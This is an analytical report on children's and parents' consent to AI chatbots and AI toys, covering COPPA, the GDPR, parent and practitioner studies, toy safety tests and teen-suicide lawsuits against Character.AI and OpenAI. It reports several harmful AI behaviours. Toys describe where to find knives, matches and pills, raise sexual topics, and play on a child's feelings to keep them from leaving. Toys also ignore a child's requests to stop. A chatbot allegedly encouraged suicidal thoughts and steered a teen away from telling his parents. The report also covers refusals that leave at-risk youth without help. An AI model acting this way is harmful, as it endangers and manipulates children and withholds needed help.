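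Personal information includes names, photographs and recordings of a child's voice. It also includes any information about the child or the parents that the operator collects online from the child and combines with an identifier, such as an email address. If a child with an account tells a chatbot about a quarrel at home, that message should therefore count as personal information.

Before collecting any of this, the operator must send the parent a notice explaining what it wants to collect, how it will use the information, and who else may receive it and why. A parent who agrees can later review what the operator has collected from the child, have it deleted, and stop further collection. The operator also may not require a child to give more information than an activity reasonably requires.

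These are real protections, and most parents can understand them. But a COPPA notice can leave out the risks and alternatives that a doctor would have to explain. The company doesn't have to tell parents how the chatbot responds to a frightened child, whether its answers get worse over a long conversation, or whether a safer product exists.

The same gap remains after the parent has agreed. An operator must ask for consent again if it materially changes its data practices, but COPPA does not require it to tell the parent if it replaces the model that writes the answers and handles the data as before. The parent's right to review covers information collected from the child, so it apparently extends to the child's messages but not to the chatbot's replies, which a parent would need to read to judge the product.

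An exception to parental consent lets a company contact a child repeatedly in response to the child's specific request. In 2024, the FTC proposed to stop companies from using this exception to send notifications that encourage children to keep using a service. It dropped the proposal in 2025, although it remained "deeply concerned" about such techniques. It accepted that the restriction seemed inconsistent with the statute and found some of the free-speech objections persuasive. A nonprofit had also suggested that the rule cover techniques that use AI chatbots to keep children engaged. The agency made no change because it had received only a few suggestions about engagement techniques, and they were varied and general.

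### Checking that a parent agreed

The operator must use a method reasonably designed to ensure that the person giving consent is the child's parent. The parent can sign and return a form, make a card payment that alerts the account holder, or speak to trained staff by phone or video. The operator can also check the parent's government identification against a database, or ask multiple-choice questions that a child would struggle to answer.

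The 2025 amendments added to this list a method the FTC had approved ten years earlier, in which the operator matches the parent's face to a photo ID. They also allow consent by text message, but only for operators that do not disclose children's data, and only with a further step such as a confirmatory message. The FTC required the further step because the child might be the one replying.

These methods help establish who is agreeing, but none tests what that person has understood. Trained staff on a video call could explain the chatbot and answer questions as a doctor would, but the rule does not require them to. An operator could fully comply by getting consent from a parent who has never used a chatbot.

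The closest thing to a review board under COPPA is a "safe harbor" program, in which an industry group holds its members to FTC-approved standards for handling children's data. Membership is voluntary, so a company can offer a product to children without a program's approval.

### The 2025 amendments and AI training

The amendments took effect in June 2025, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of them. A company must now let a parent agree to the collection and use of a child's data without agreeing to its being shared with third parties, unless the sharing is "integral" to the service. Any other sharing requires separate consent.

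Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025) quotes the FTC's view that sharing data "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" is not integral to the service. Akin Gump's *New COPPA Obligations for AI Technologies Collecting Data from Children* (2025) adds that companies can no longer keep children's data indefinitely, and that voiceprints and facial templates now count as personal information.

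The new requirement for separate consent applies only when a company discloses children's data to a third party. A company that trains its own model on children's conversations is not disclosing them, so it apparently needs only the general consent, as long as its notice describes the training. The requirement matters more for, say, a homework app that uses another company's model. If that company wants to train on the children's messages, the app must ask parents separately.

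This part of COPPA best fits what parents know. Whether another company may train AI on a child's words depends mostly on what the family is comfortable with, and a parent can decide that without predicting how a chatbot will behave after months of use.

Another amendment shows that the rule has little to do with safety. A service can record a child's spoken question without parental consent if it collects no other personal information, uses the recording only to respond, and deletes it immediately afterward. A voice assistant that gives the child terrible advice could still qualify, because the conditions cover only what the service collects and how it handles the recording.

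### The European rule

Article 8 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the age at which children can consent to online services' use of their personal data at 16, but allows each country to lower it to 13. Germany kept 16, France chose 15 and Sweden chose 13. For a younger child, someone with parental responsibility must give or authorize the consent. The company must make reasonable efforts to verify this, but Article 8 does not list accepted methods, while COPPA, the US children's online privacy law, does.

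Article 8 of the GDPR applies only when a company relies on consent as its legal basis for using a child's data. A company may be able to avoid asking a parent by relying on another basis, such as the need to carry out a contract, although national laws limit the contracts that children can make. COPPA requires a parent's consent unless one of its listed exceptions applies.

The GDPR's preamble adds that parental consent should not be necessary for preventive or counseling services offered directly to a child. This resembles Lord Fraser's reasoning about contraceptive advice. A companion chatbot designed mainly for entertainment would be a poor fit for the GDPR exception, though its maker might want to claim it.

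### When a school agrees for the parent

The FTC has long allowed a school to consent in a parent's place if the company uses pupils' data only for the school's educational purposes. Under the agency's guidance, the company must give the school the notice a parent would otherwise receive, and let the school review the data and have it deleted. The FTC also recommends that the school or district make the decision, not an individual teacher, and that it tell parents which services it has approved.

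In 2023, the FTC brought a case against Edmodo, an online classroom platform whose terms made schools and teachers solely responsible for complying with COPPA. The FTC alleged that Edmodo had not given them the information they needed to consent on parents' behalf, and had used pupils' data for advertising, which a school cannot authorize.

In 2024 the FTC proposed writing the school exception into the COPPA rule, but it postponed this in 2025 because the Department of Education was planning to change its own rules on student records. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the FTC will watch those changes before deciding whether to amend the COPPA rule. Until then, the exception depends on guidance.

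Unlike a parent, a school district can try a product with many pupils and compare results with other districts, and a company will notice the loss of a district's contract more than the loss of one family. But many districts probably have nobody who can test a language model over months of use, and the FTC's limits concern data, so they do not require such testing.

A district also has its own interests, because cheap software can save staff time. In this respect it is more like New York's child welfare agency during the HIV trials than like a parent. Pupils may find it hard to refuse a tool that the rest of the class is using. If the school agrees without involving parents, it decides without drawing on what they know about their own child.

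### What parents know about chatbot use

If the law required parents to judge whether a chatbot was safe, the value of their judgment would depend on what they knew. The largest recent survey of what parents know concerns teenagers, for whom COPPA does not require parental consent. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 and their parents, carried out in September and October 2025. Sixty-four percent of the teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teenager did.

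Most of that gap seems to come from parents who were unsure rather than confidently wrong. About three in ten did not know whether their teenager used chatbots, and only 18% said their teenager did not, half the share of teenagers who did not report using them. Unsure parents can ask, but roughly four in ten parents had never talked to their teenager about chatbots. These totals do not show how many parents were wrong about their own child.

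An earlier survey, cited in *LLMs and Childhood Safety* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found a wider gap, with 58% of students aged 12 to 18 using ChatGPT for schoolwork and 30% of parents knowing about it. Parents may have become better informed since then, but the comparison is rough because the two surveys used different questions and covered different age groups.

Parents' approval depends heavily on the use. About eight in ten would accept their teenager using a chatbot to search for information, and about six in ten would accept help with schoolwork. Fewer than a third would accept casual conversation, and only 18% would accept emotional support or advice, the one use that a majority opposed. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 12% of teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. If their parents held the same views as other parents, about one teenager in ten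 had used a chatbot this way without a parent who was comfortable with it.

Three in ten parents in lower-income households would accept emotional support from a chatbot, a higher share than in middle- or upper-income households. McClain and colleagues do not explain the difference. These parents may be comparing the chatbot with no help at all, because a therapist costs too much. That would be a reasonable way to decide, but it has the same weakness as the defense of the Baltimore lead study.

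An independent review board approved the survey before anyone asked the teenagers whether they used chatbots. No such board had to approve the chatbots.

### What parents notice in a conversation

Parents may know that their child uses a chatbot without being able to judge what it writes. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* describes interviews in which researchers showed parents sample exchanges, each consisting of one message from a child and one reply. An AI model wrote the samples, and four parents rated 66 of them for realism and for how much they would worry. The researchers kept 12 that seemed realistic but had divided the raters, and showed these to 24 other parents of children aged 6 to 18.

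Twenty of the 24 parents worried about what a message might reveal about the child's intentions, and 13 complained that the chatbot had missed what the child meant. In one exchange, a child asked how to get only perfect scores and never make mistakes in class. The chatbot encouraged a healthier attitude to mistakes and offered study strategies, but one parent wanted it to ask what the child was struggling with. In another exchange, the chatbot refused to explain how to open a door without a key. One parent thought it "seems that it's broken", because a child could have more than one reason for asking.

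These parents were good at thinking about the child who wrote a message, and they would know more than the chatbot about what a message from their own child meant. The interviews cannot show whether they would recognize a dangerous reply, because there were no agreed right answers and the researchers had deliberately chosen exchanges that divide parents.

Single exchanges also cannot show whether a chatbot's behavior gets worse over a conversation. The researchers had tried having four parents review longer conversations, and those parents raised similar concerns but took three to five times as long. Four parents are too few to show that longer conversations add nothing, and the extra time would also be a problem at home.

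Twenty of the 24 parents wanted alerts about worrying activity, and 13 wanted to be able to read full transcripts. But of the 21 whose child had used a chatbot, 10 did not monitor that use. Even willing parents may not have time to. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected 253 real conversations that 11 people aged 13 to 21 had held on Character.ai, a service where users talk to invented characters. Some took up to 40 minutes to read. Reading one of that length every day would take a parent more than four and a half hours a week.

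Yu and colleagues showed excerpts from these conversations to eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology. Parents tended to judge by single events, and could rate a whole exchange as high risk because of one mention of suicide or one flirtatious message. The experts looked more for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence on a character. The experts mostly wanted the company to alert parents only in a crisis, because they feared that constant oversight would damage teenagers' trust. Many parents also wanted alerts about sex, drugs and bullying.

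A parent who judges a chatbot by single events could approve one that never writes anything shocking while the child slowly withdraws from friends. This is a serious weakness, because a parent deciding at sign-up or after a short trial has no pattern to look at. But watching for single events is also useful, because the first mention of suicide may be the only warning, and a parent can respond to it the same evening.

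Some of the disagreement was about values. One parent objected to a storyline that resembled cheating because it undermined what she had taught her children about commitment. An expert might see the same scene as a chance for a teenager to think about relationships. We can't determine which of them is right from expertise in child development, and families have a strong claim to decide such questions themselves.

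The study is weak evidence that experts judge better. It was small, people needed only a relevant degree to count as experts, and parents with such a background were grouped with the experts instead of the parents. Nobody checked whether the conversations had harmed the young people in them, so nobody knows whose warnings were accurate.

### What specialists notice, and where they disagree

Professionals who work with children in trouble see dangers that a parent testing a chatbot could easily miss. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 of these professionals, including social workers, therapists and psychologists. The researchers used documented cases of harm to invent 12 messages from young people at risk, and collected real chatbot replies to each. Every participant saw two or three messages, each with two replies side by side.

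Some replies contained nothing that an ordinary content filter would block. A 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and a chatbot helped without mentioning the partner's age. Another young person had failed a test and asked where to find high bridges. Correct advice could also fail to help. One participant thought the 14-year-old would never call a sexual assault hotline, because the child did not see the relationship as violent.

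The practitioners also saw harm in refusals, which many safety tests count as successes. A young person who has finally asked for help may take a refusal as proof that there isn't any. A parent trying out a chatbot, though, would probably find a refusal reassuring. Still, parents and practitioners had similar views once both had examples to read. Sixteen of the 24 parents interviewed about moderation wanted the chatbot to refer a child to a parent or another source of support, as did most of the practitioners.

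Specialists do not always agree either. When a chatbot told one child to speak to their mother, one practitioner thought this could be very dangerous and another approved. The right answer depends on the mother, and neither the chatbot nor the practitioners knew anything about her. Expert reviewers could therefore check whether a chatbot asks about a child's situation and directs the child to suitable people, but they could not decide what every child should be told. A parent can sometimes supply the missing facts, unless the parent is the source of the danger.

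Cha and colleagues held their interviews in July and August 2025, so newer chatbots may answer these messages better. They also used single exchanges, which could not show whether practitioners are better than parents at spotting problems that develop over weeks.

### Does a parent's decision make a child safer?

A University of Kansas experiment came closer to testing parents' skill. In *The critical need for expert oversight of ChatGPT*, Leslie-Miller and colleagues (2024) gave 116 parents texts on children's health topics such as sleep and diet. Experts wrote some of the texts, and ChatGPT produced others under an expert's supervision. The parents saw little difference between them, and where their ratings differed, they trusted the ChatGPT texts more.

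This shows that parents cannot reliably tell who wrote a piece of advice. They may still be able to tell good advice from bad, since the supervised ChatGPT texts may have been sound. To test that, researchers would have to include texts with known errors and see whether parents found the errors.

These studies measured what parents knew, what worried them and what they said they wanted. None followed families to see what happened after a parent allowed or refused a chatbot. A parent who does badly on these measures can still protect a child by noticing that the child has stopped sleeping, and even a well-informed parent may approve a chatbot that later harms the child.

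A more direct test would use several chatbots whose behavior over long conversations researchers had already measured. Parents would read the usual notices, try each product for half an hour and choose one for their child. If they chose the safer products no more often than chance, parental permission would do little to screen out dangerous chatbots, although it would still let families refuse products that conflict with their values. A second study could follow children for several months, comparing families where a parent had to approve the chatbot with families where nobody had to.

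Any such study would need parents' permission to enroll children, and Cha and colleagues point out that the young people at highest risk are the least likely to appear in research that requires parental consent. The results would therefore be weakest for children whose parents pay little attention or are themselves the danger. A rule based on parental consent is also most likely to fail these children.

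## AI toys: whether a young child can assent to a machine that talks back

Toy makers now put chatbots inside teddy bears and small robots that can talk with a child for an hour while no adult is in the room. The child may be three years old and unable to read. US privacy law requires a parent's agreement to data collection but not the child's.

### How the toys work and who is involved

An AI toy records what a child says and sends it over the internet to a language model, which writes a reply that the toy plays aloud. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the yearly toy safety report from the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, found that toys differ in when they listen. One recorded only while the user held down a button. Another waited for a wake word and kept recording for ten seconds after the user stopped talking. A third listened all the time, which the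 researchers discovered when it joined in a nearby conversation.

Mattel's Hello Barbie, a talking doll from 2015, sent children's speech to company computers as AI toys do, but those computers picked each answer from thousands of lines that writers had scripted. A reviewer could have read every line before the doll went on sale. Nobody can review all of an AI toy's replies in advance, because the model writes new ones during the conversation.

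Some makers advertise toys that remember earlier conversations, but other toys remember very little. When a tester told Miko 3, a small robot on wheels, that his favorite color was blue and then asked what his favorite color was, it couldn't tell him.

Toy companies usually design the character, add filters and pay an AI company for the language model. OpenAI told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use its models, yet it let toy makers use them in products for much younger children, provided the makers kept minors safe. PIRG later found more than 20 toys running on ChatGPT, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. PIRG researchers also built imitation teddy bear chatbots on three major AI platforms, in under 15 minutes and with little vetting.

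The AI company depends on the toy maker to make a product designed for adults safe for a child. The parent has to trust both companies, sometimes without knowing which AI company is involved. Curio, which makes a stuffed rocket called Grok, named its AI suppliers only in the fine print, and neither the packaging nor the product page for Miko 3 identified the AI model.

### What the testers found

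PIRG bought four AI toys in 2025: the Grok rocket (sold for ages 3 to 12), Miko 3 (ages 5 to 10), a teddy bear called Kumma from the company FoloToy, and a plastic robot that could not stay online long enough to test. Researchers asked the other three about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, both in short exchanges and in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. The researchers also told the toys they were leaving.

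In short exchanges, the toys mostly dodged questions about sex and drugs. But Miko 3, set for a five-year-old, told a tester where to find matches, and Kumma suggested where to look for knives and pills. In long conversations, Kumma's filters failed. After a tester mentioned "kink", the bear explained several kinds, and in another conversation it brought up sexual role play between teachers and students, which the tester had not mentioned.

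Adults asked these questions, and Murray and colleagues admit that a child is unlikely to ask them in the same way. The tests are good evidence of what the filters let through, but not of how often a child would hear it. In January 2026, the nonprofit Common Sense Media published its own tests of three toys. *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of the replies were unsuitable for children. That share also depends on which questions the testers chose.

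Soon after the report on Kumma, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules, according to OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). FoloToy also stopped selling its AI toys for a time, and The National (2025) reports that it changed the bear after an internal safety audit. The changes seem to have worked. When PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

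Alilo, which sells a plastic bunny for children as young as three, announced a "rigorous and detailed" review after failing PIRG's tests in 2025, but in 2026 the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers. A stuffed panda from GoLabs listed ten places to look for knives. The filters on both toys became less reliable as conversations went on, as researchers have also found with chatbots on screens. A robotic pet from Ropet unexpectedly photographed a researcher while a setting meant to prevent this was on.

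These results helped persuade retailers to act. On November 23, 2026, more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys until independent tests showed they were safe. Verghese (2026), writing for the advocacy group Fairplay in *Breaking News*, reports that Amazon removed most AI toys from its US and Canadian sites within days and that eBay decided on December 4 to remove them worldwide. Amazon now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys, but has not explained how it will decide.

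Two states have gone further with temporary bans. According to *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026), California's four-year ban on making and selling certain chatbot toys for children under 16 starts in January 2027. New York's five-year ban, which covers toys intended for children 12 and under, starts in February 2027. Both laws concern making and selling toys, so they apparently don't affect toys that families already own.

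### How children treat the toys

In October 2025, researchers at the University of Washington gave three Curio toys to eight children aged 6 to 11 and watched them play. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the children began by asking each toy its name, birthday and favorite color, as they might ask a new classmate. One girl, called Ivy in the paper, hugged a toy after it told her its favorite number. She was disappointed to learn that it had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to reach her.

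The children also tested the toy's limits by giving it harder and harder sums, and they cheered when it failed. One boy, Logan, found it "weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12". When he called the toy evil, it denied this. He asked whether an evil person would say the same, and the toy replied, "You got me there." Other children called it ugly, dumb or fake. It stayed friendly or apologized whatever they said, and the insults got worse.

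So a child can hug a toy and doubt it in the same afternoon, which makes it hard to sort children into those who understand that the toy is a machine and those who don't. The study was also small and used one brand, and the children were used to working with the adults in the room, so it provides little evidence about a four-year-old alone with a toy for months.

Research on other devices offers some evidence of how younger children might respond. *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies in which three- and four-year-olds were more likely than older children to attribute feelings or intentions to machines that responded to them. In one study, children aged 3 to 8 did not consistently distinguish AI minds from human ones. In another, children aged 4 to 11 thought that Amazon's voice assistant Alexa had more humanlike thoughts and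 emotions than a robot vacuum cleaner. A toy that talks about its own feelings may seem even more human, but that study did not include one.

The same researchers asked 106 American children in grades 3 to 8 how AI reasons. Those in grades 3 to 5 often thought AI could reason simply because it was technology. No seventh graders gave that explanation, and most of them described AI as finding patterns in data. Many children therefore reach the top of the age range for these toys without an accurate idea of how the toys work.

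### Does the child know what the toy is?

Assent requires only the understanding that a child of that age can have. A four-year-old doesn't need to know what a language model is. Three simpler facts matter more: the toy is a machine, it will not be hurt if the child stops playing, and other people may learn what the child tells it. Many four-year-olds could probably understand the first two, at least in part, if an adult explained them.

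The toys often contradict the adult. Miko 3 told a tester that it would feel "very sad" if the tester went away. Kumma introduces itself as "your best AI friend". CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reports that toys in Common Sense Media's tests agreed when the tester said "I think you're my best friend". A doctor is supposed to correct a child's misunderstanding before asking for assent, but these toys create the misunderstanding, and the companies that make them benefit if it lasts.

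Children have always played with toys that have pretend feelings, and no one accuses a puppeteer of deceiving the audience when a puppet weeps at the end of a show. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told CapRadio that magical thinking is normal up to about five and is healthy with ordinary toys. A child who decides that a teddy bear is sad has made up the sadness, and can just as easily decide that the bear has cheered up. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) gives the general rule as "90% kid and 10% toy". With Miko 3, however, the software supplies the sadness, even when somebody asks a sincere question about it. A toy could play a sad dragon in a story and still answer truthfully when a child asks whether it minds being switched off.

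### Does the child know what will happen?

No adult can predict what an AI toy will say in its third month, so it would be unreasonable to expect a child to. But children can think about particular events if shown what might happen. The University of Washington researchers gave the children comic strips that stopped at an awkward moment and asked them to draw the rest.

In one strip, a child tells the toy a secret and the toy repeats it in front of the family. Elias drew himself throwing the toy in the trash. Ivy drew hers alone in the playroom and decided to tell it no more secrets. In another strip, the toy has forgotten the child's friends and asks for a paid subscription to remember them. Sofia argued with the toy about whether she needed to pay $4.99 a month. She understood the request but treated the toy as the seller, when in real life a company would set the price.

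The researchers used the strips to study children's expectations, but parents could use something similar before the first play session. A four-year-old might follow the story better if a parent acted it out with an ordinary stuffed animal. The child would then be agreeing to something fairly specific, such as playing with a bear that might tell other people what it hears. But this would cover only the problems the parent had thought of, and few parents would think to act out a toy that takes photographs when its camera setting doesn't allow them.

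### Is the child free to refuse?

Most children who unwrap a talking robot will want to play with it immediately. Their eagerness is more than a failure to object, which US research rules do not count as assent, but it shows only that they like what is happening now. It does not show that they agree to risks they don't know about, just as a baby who chews a painted toy has not agreed to the lead in the paint. The manufacturer also tries to encourage this eagerness. Miko 3 awards "gems" for each day of play, and children can exchange the gems for stickers, so a child who runs to it every morning may be responding to the reward.

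Refusal is more informative, if somebody notices it. A four-year-old may say no, turn away, go quiet, hide the toy under a cushion or hit it. But the same behavior can mean different things. One girl in the play sessions shook a toy to wake it up, and later a group of children shook and banged it to make it stop. Banging can also just be fun. An adult who knows the child can usually tell what the behavior means.

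Children who did refuse clearly often had no effect on the toy. The Curio toys needed the phrase "go to sleep" to switch off. Elias tried "go to bed" and then asked the toy to go to bed "for like two seconds", but it kept suggesting things to do. He complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". Another boy repeatedly told a toy to stop playing a song he disliked, without success. The researchers had asked for each child's assent and promised that anyone could leave the study without penalty, so withdrawing from the research was easier than getting the toy to be quiet.

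Even "go to sleep" did not always work right away, and these children were at least six and had adults nearby to tell them the right words. A four-year-old at home may never work out what to say. A child can end a game with an ordinary toy by putting it down, but a toy that is still listening can start talking again.

Some toys also discourage children from stopping. When PIRG's testers announced that they were leaving, Grok sometimes replied "Oh, no. Bummer" and suggested another game. Miko 3 once showed a frightened expression, covered its face with its hands and moved from side to side. When a tester wanted to go play with friends, Miko started a nursery rhyme video. PIRG could not tell whether Miko's designers intended that response to keep children playing.

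A four-year-old who thinks the robot really is frightened has to choose between continuing to play and upsetting a friend, when there is nobody to upset. Assent has to be free of pressure, and this pressure is based on a falsehood. A defender of the toys might reply that real friends are also sorry when someone leaves, and that children need to learn to go home anyway. That argument has some force for a ten-year-old, who may find the robot's protest funny, but it is much weaker for a four-year-old who believes it. PIRG's tests with adults could not measure how strongly the pressure affects children.

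The problem seems fixable. In PIRG's 2026 tests, Miko 3 protested less often than before when testers ended a conversation, and its chatbot could be switched off completely.

### Protection by design, or a continuing practice

Some people think it is pointless to ask a young child to assent to an AI toy, and that adults should focus on which toys are sold. Michigan Public (2025) quotes Rachel Franz of Fairplay: "It's ridiculous to expect young children to avoid potential harm here." US research rules offer some support for this view, since a review board can waive a very young child's assent and rely on its own judgment of the risks. The bans in California and New York apply similar reasoning to products.

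Common Sense Media says a better toy would avoid encouraging emotional dependence, add to a child's contact with people without replacing it, and be honest about what AI is in a way that suits the child's age. None of the products it examined met these conditions. For now, Common Sense Media (2026) advises against AI toys for children aged five and under and urges caution up to the age of 12. It also found that only 22% of parents wanted an AI toy to be a companion and 56% did not, so many of the toys may be acting as companions against the buyer's wishes.

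The other approach treats assent as something adults keep checking while the child plays. A parent would stay nearby, notice whether the child was enjoying the toy, and put it away at the first sign of distress. The American Academy of Pediatrics leaned toward this view of assent in medicine. This approach also takes account of the particular child, since a toy that passes every safety test may still frighten a child who is scared of voices in the dark.

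Its weakness is that it needs an adult who is paying attention, and many parents buy toys partly so they can do something else. Common Sense Media reports that 79% of parents were concerned about difficulty setting limits on their child's use of AI toys. A toy that detects reluctance in the child's voice would be a bad solution, because it would have to monitor the child's emotions, and a company that gains from longer play would decide what counted as reluctance. Simpler features would help more. Dangol and colleagues recommend toys that let children decide when to pause or stop. A toy could accept any ordinary way of saying stop, switch off when a child lays it face down, and stay silent until someone picks it up again.

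These approaches are compatible, but the first has to come before the second. A four-year-old's agreement cannot make a dangerous toy acceptable, any more than a parent's permission can make an excessively risky study acceptable. The child's wishes still matter, because a child who knows far too little to accept a risk may still know that they want something to stop.

Adults also have much less reason to overrule that refusal than they do in medicine. Doctors sometimes treat a screaming child because the child will be worse off without the treatment, and the National Commission allowed a similar exception for some research. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that chatbots may help with learning a language, but so can a teacher, a parent or a song, so adults don't need to make a child talk to a toy. They can therefore accept every refusal, including doubtful ones, and lose very little if the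 child was only tired.

A toy that ignores a refusal fails by either standard, and an independent laboratory could test for this before the toy goes on sale. It could collect the words and gestures that three- to five-year-olds use to end a game, try each one on the toy after one minute and again after half an hour, and count how often the toy goes quiet and stays quiet. Parents would find the results easy to understand and use, for example that a toy kept talking after four out of ten requests to stop.

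## Companion chatbots and teenagers: the parent as gatekeeper and monitor

Parents of teenagers are expected to act as gatekeepers, who decide whether their child may use a product, and as monitors, who watch what happens afterward. A parent in the room can see a four-year-old push a talking bear away, but teenagers mostly talk to chatbots alone on their phones, and others notice something only if the teenager's mood or habits change. Two American boys died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots, and both boys' parents say they did not know what their son was writing.

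### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Character.AI offers companion chatbots, which talk like people and can sustain a relationship over many sessions. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, two former Google employees founded the company in 2021, and its users invented most of the characters. Sewell Setzer III of Florida began using the service in April 2023, soon after he turned 14, and died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October, alleging that the app had drawn him into a sexual and romantic relationship with a chatbot and caused his death.

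Sewell accepted the terms of service himself. Character.AI let Americans sign up from the age of 13 without asking a parent, and he was too old for the US children's privacy law to cover him. Garcia alleged that he paid for a subscription with a card he normally used for snacks at school.

According to Garcia, Sewell's parents saw that something was wrong when he became withdrawn and quit the school basketball team. They restricted his phone and took him to a therapist, but neither they nor the therapist knew about the chatbot. They monitored him attentively, but they could see only the effects on him, which might have had many causes.

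The company stored the conversations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), state attorneys general have since said that the company links each chat to a user's profile and gave risk scores to users it flagged. That describes the data it held in 2026, and it may not have scored users this way when Sewell was alive.

Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, follows the case through the court's docket. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred all of Garcia's claims, and that its app was not a product under product liability law. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let most of the others proceed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its defects rather than the ideas expressed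 in it. One alleged defect was the lack of age verification, without which a company cannot tell which users need a parent's consent.

The two sides told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and on October 15 Garcia dismissed the case permanently. The terms do not appear on the docket, and no jury heard the evidence. As of October 25, 2026, Moen had found no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

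### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and died in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, with claims including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They allege in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) that the chatbot encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from telling them. They knew he used ChatGPT for homework, but found the other conversations only after his death, when his father looked through his phone.

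OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but the company did not ask parents for it. In its November 2025 response to the suit, OpenAI argued that Adam had broken its terms by using ChatGPT without that permission and by discussing self-harm. The company denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times.

The Raines' most serious allegation about oversight is that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. J. B. Branch's summary of the complaint in Issues in Science and Technology, *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen’s Friend*, adds that the chatbot allegedly never ended the conversations. The family contrasts this with OpenAI's practice of blocking requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

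Ending a conversation may not help a young person in despair, who could take it as proof that no help exists. But OpenAI could, for example, have brought in a trained person or told a parent. Any parent would understand a message saying that their son was writing about suicide. If the allegation is true, OpenAI was in much the same position as the Kennedy Krieger Institute when it had the dust readings from Ericka Grimes's house.

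On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable as a conversation grows.

The Raines' case is still at an early stage. On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including theirs, be coordinated so that they could share evidence and legal rulings (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In July, with about two dozen cases pending, lawyers for the families expected at least 50. The litigation could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In October, eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI on a single day (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

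### What a teenager's "I agree" is worth

OpenAI's defense relies partly on terms that a 16-year-old accepted. In the United States, people under 18 can make contracts, but they can usually cancel ("disaffirm") them until a reasonable time after they turn 18. The other party remains bound. California's Family Code gives the same right to the heirs of a minor who dies. The Raines may therefore be able to cancel whatever contract their son made with OpenAI, although they would still have to prove that ChatGPT was defective and contributed to his death.

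Courts sometimes hold young people to terms of service. In 2008, a federal judge in Virginia held students to the terms of the plagiarism checker Turnitin because they had benefited from using it. In 2015, a federal appeals court found that minors who kept using Facebook after suing it had shown that they did not want to cancel their agreement. A teenager who sues while still using a chatbot could face the same objection. That objection would not apply to a boy who has died, but a company could still argue that he had benefited from the service.

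Terms of service affect where families can sue and what they can recover. A Texas mother told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration, a private process that replaces a trial, because her son had accepted its terms at 15. She said the terms also capped the company's liability at $100. Character.AI denied claiming such a cap in her case.

A parent's signature counts for more, but it does not bind the child to everything either. Parents who set up Amazon's Alexa accepted terms that required arbitration. When children sued Amazon for recording their voices, the company tried to hold them to those terms. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that the children could go to court because they had not signed anything and their claims did not depend on the contract.

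Florida's Supreme Court has allowed parents to agree to arbitrate a child's claim, but not to waive the claim against a business in advance. In 2005, it enforced an arbitration clause that a mother had signed for her son, who was killed by hyenas on a safari. Three years later, it refused to enforce a waiver that a father had signed for a 14-year-old who died riding an all-terrain vehicle at a commercial track. The legislature later allowed waivers for risks inherent in an activity. California courts enforce parents' waivers more readily.

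These rules resemble the ruling in *Grimes* that a signed consent form does not end a researcher's duties. They also leave a gap, because independent review comes only after the harm. Many courts must approve the settlement of a child's claim, since a parent may accept too little, and a California probate court approved Character.AI's group settlement in July 2026. Nobody independent had reviewed what the children agreed to before they were harmed.

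Another flaw in OpenAI's permission clause was that parents might never hear of it. A parent cannot act as gatekeeper if the company asks only the teenager whether the parent agrees.

### Two different responses

Character.AI first added protections for minors and later stopped offering them the product. It introduced a separate model for teenagers in late 2024. In March 2025, it added a weekly email telling parents how much time their child had spent on the service and which characters the child talked to most. The email did not include the conversations, and it was sent only if the teenager entered a parent's email address.

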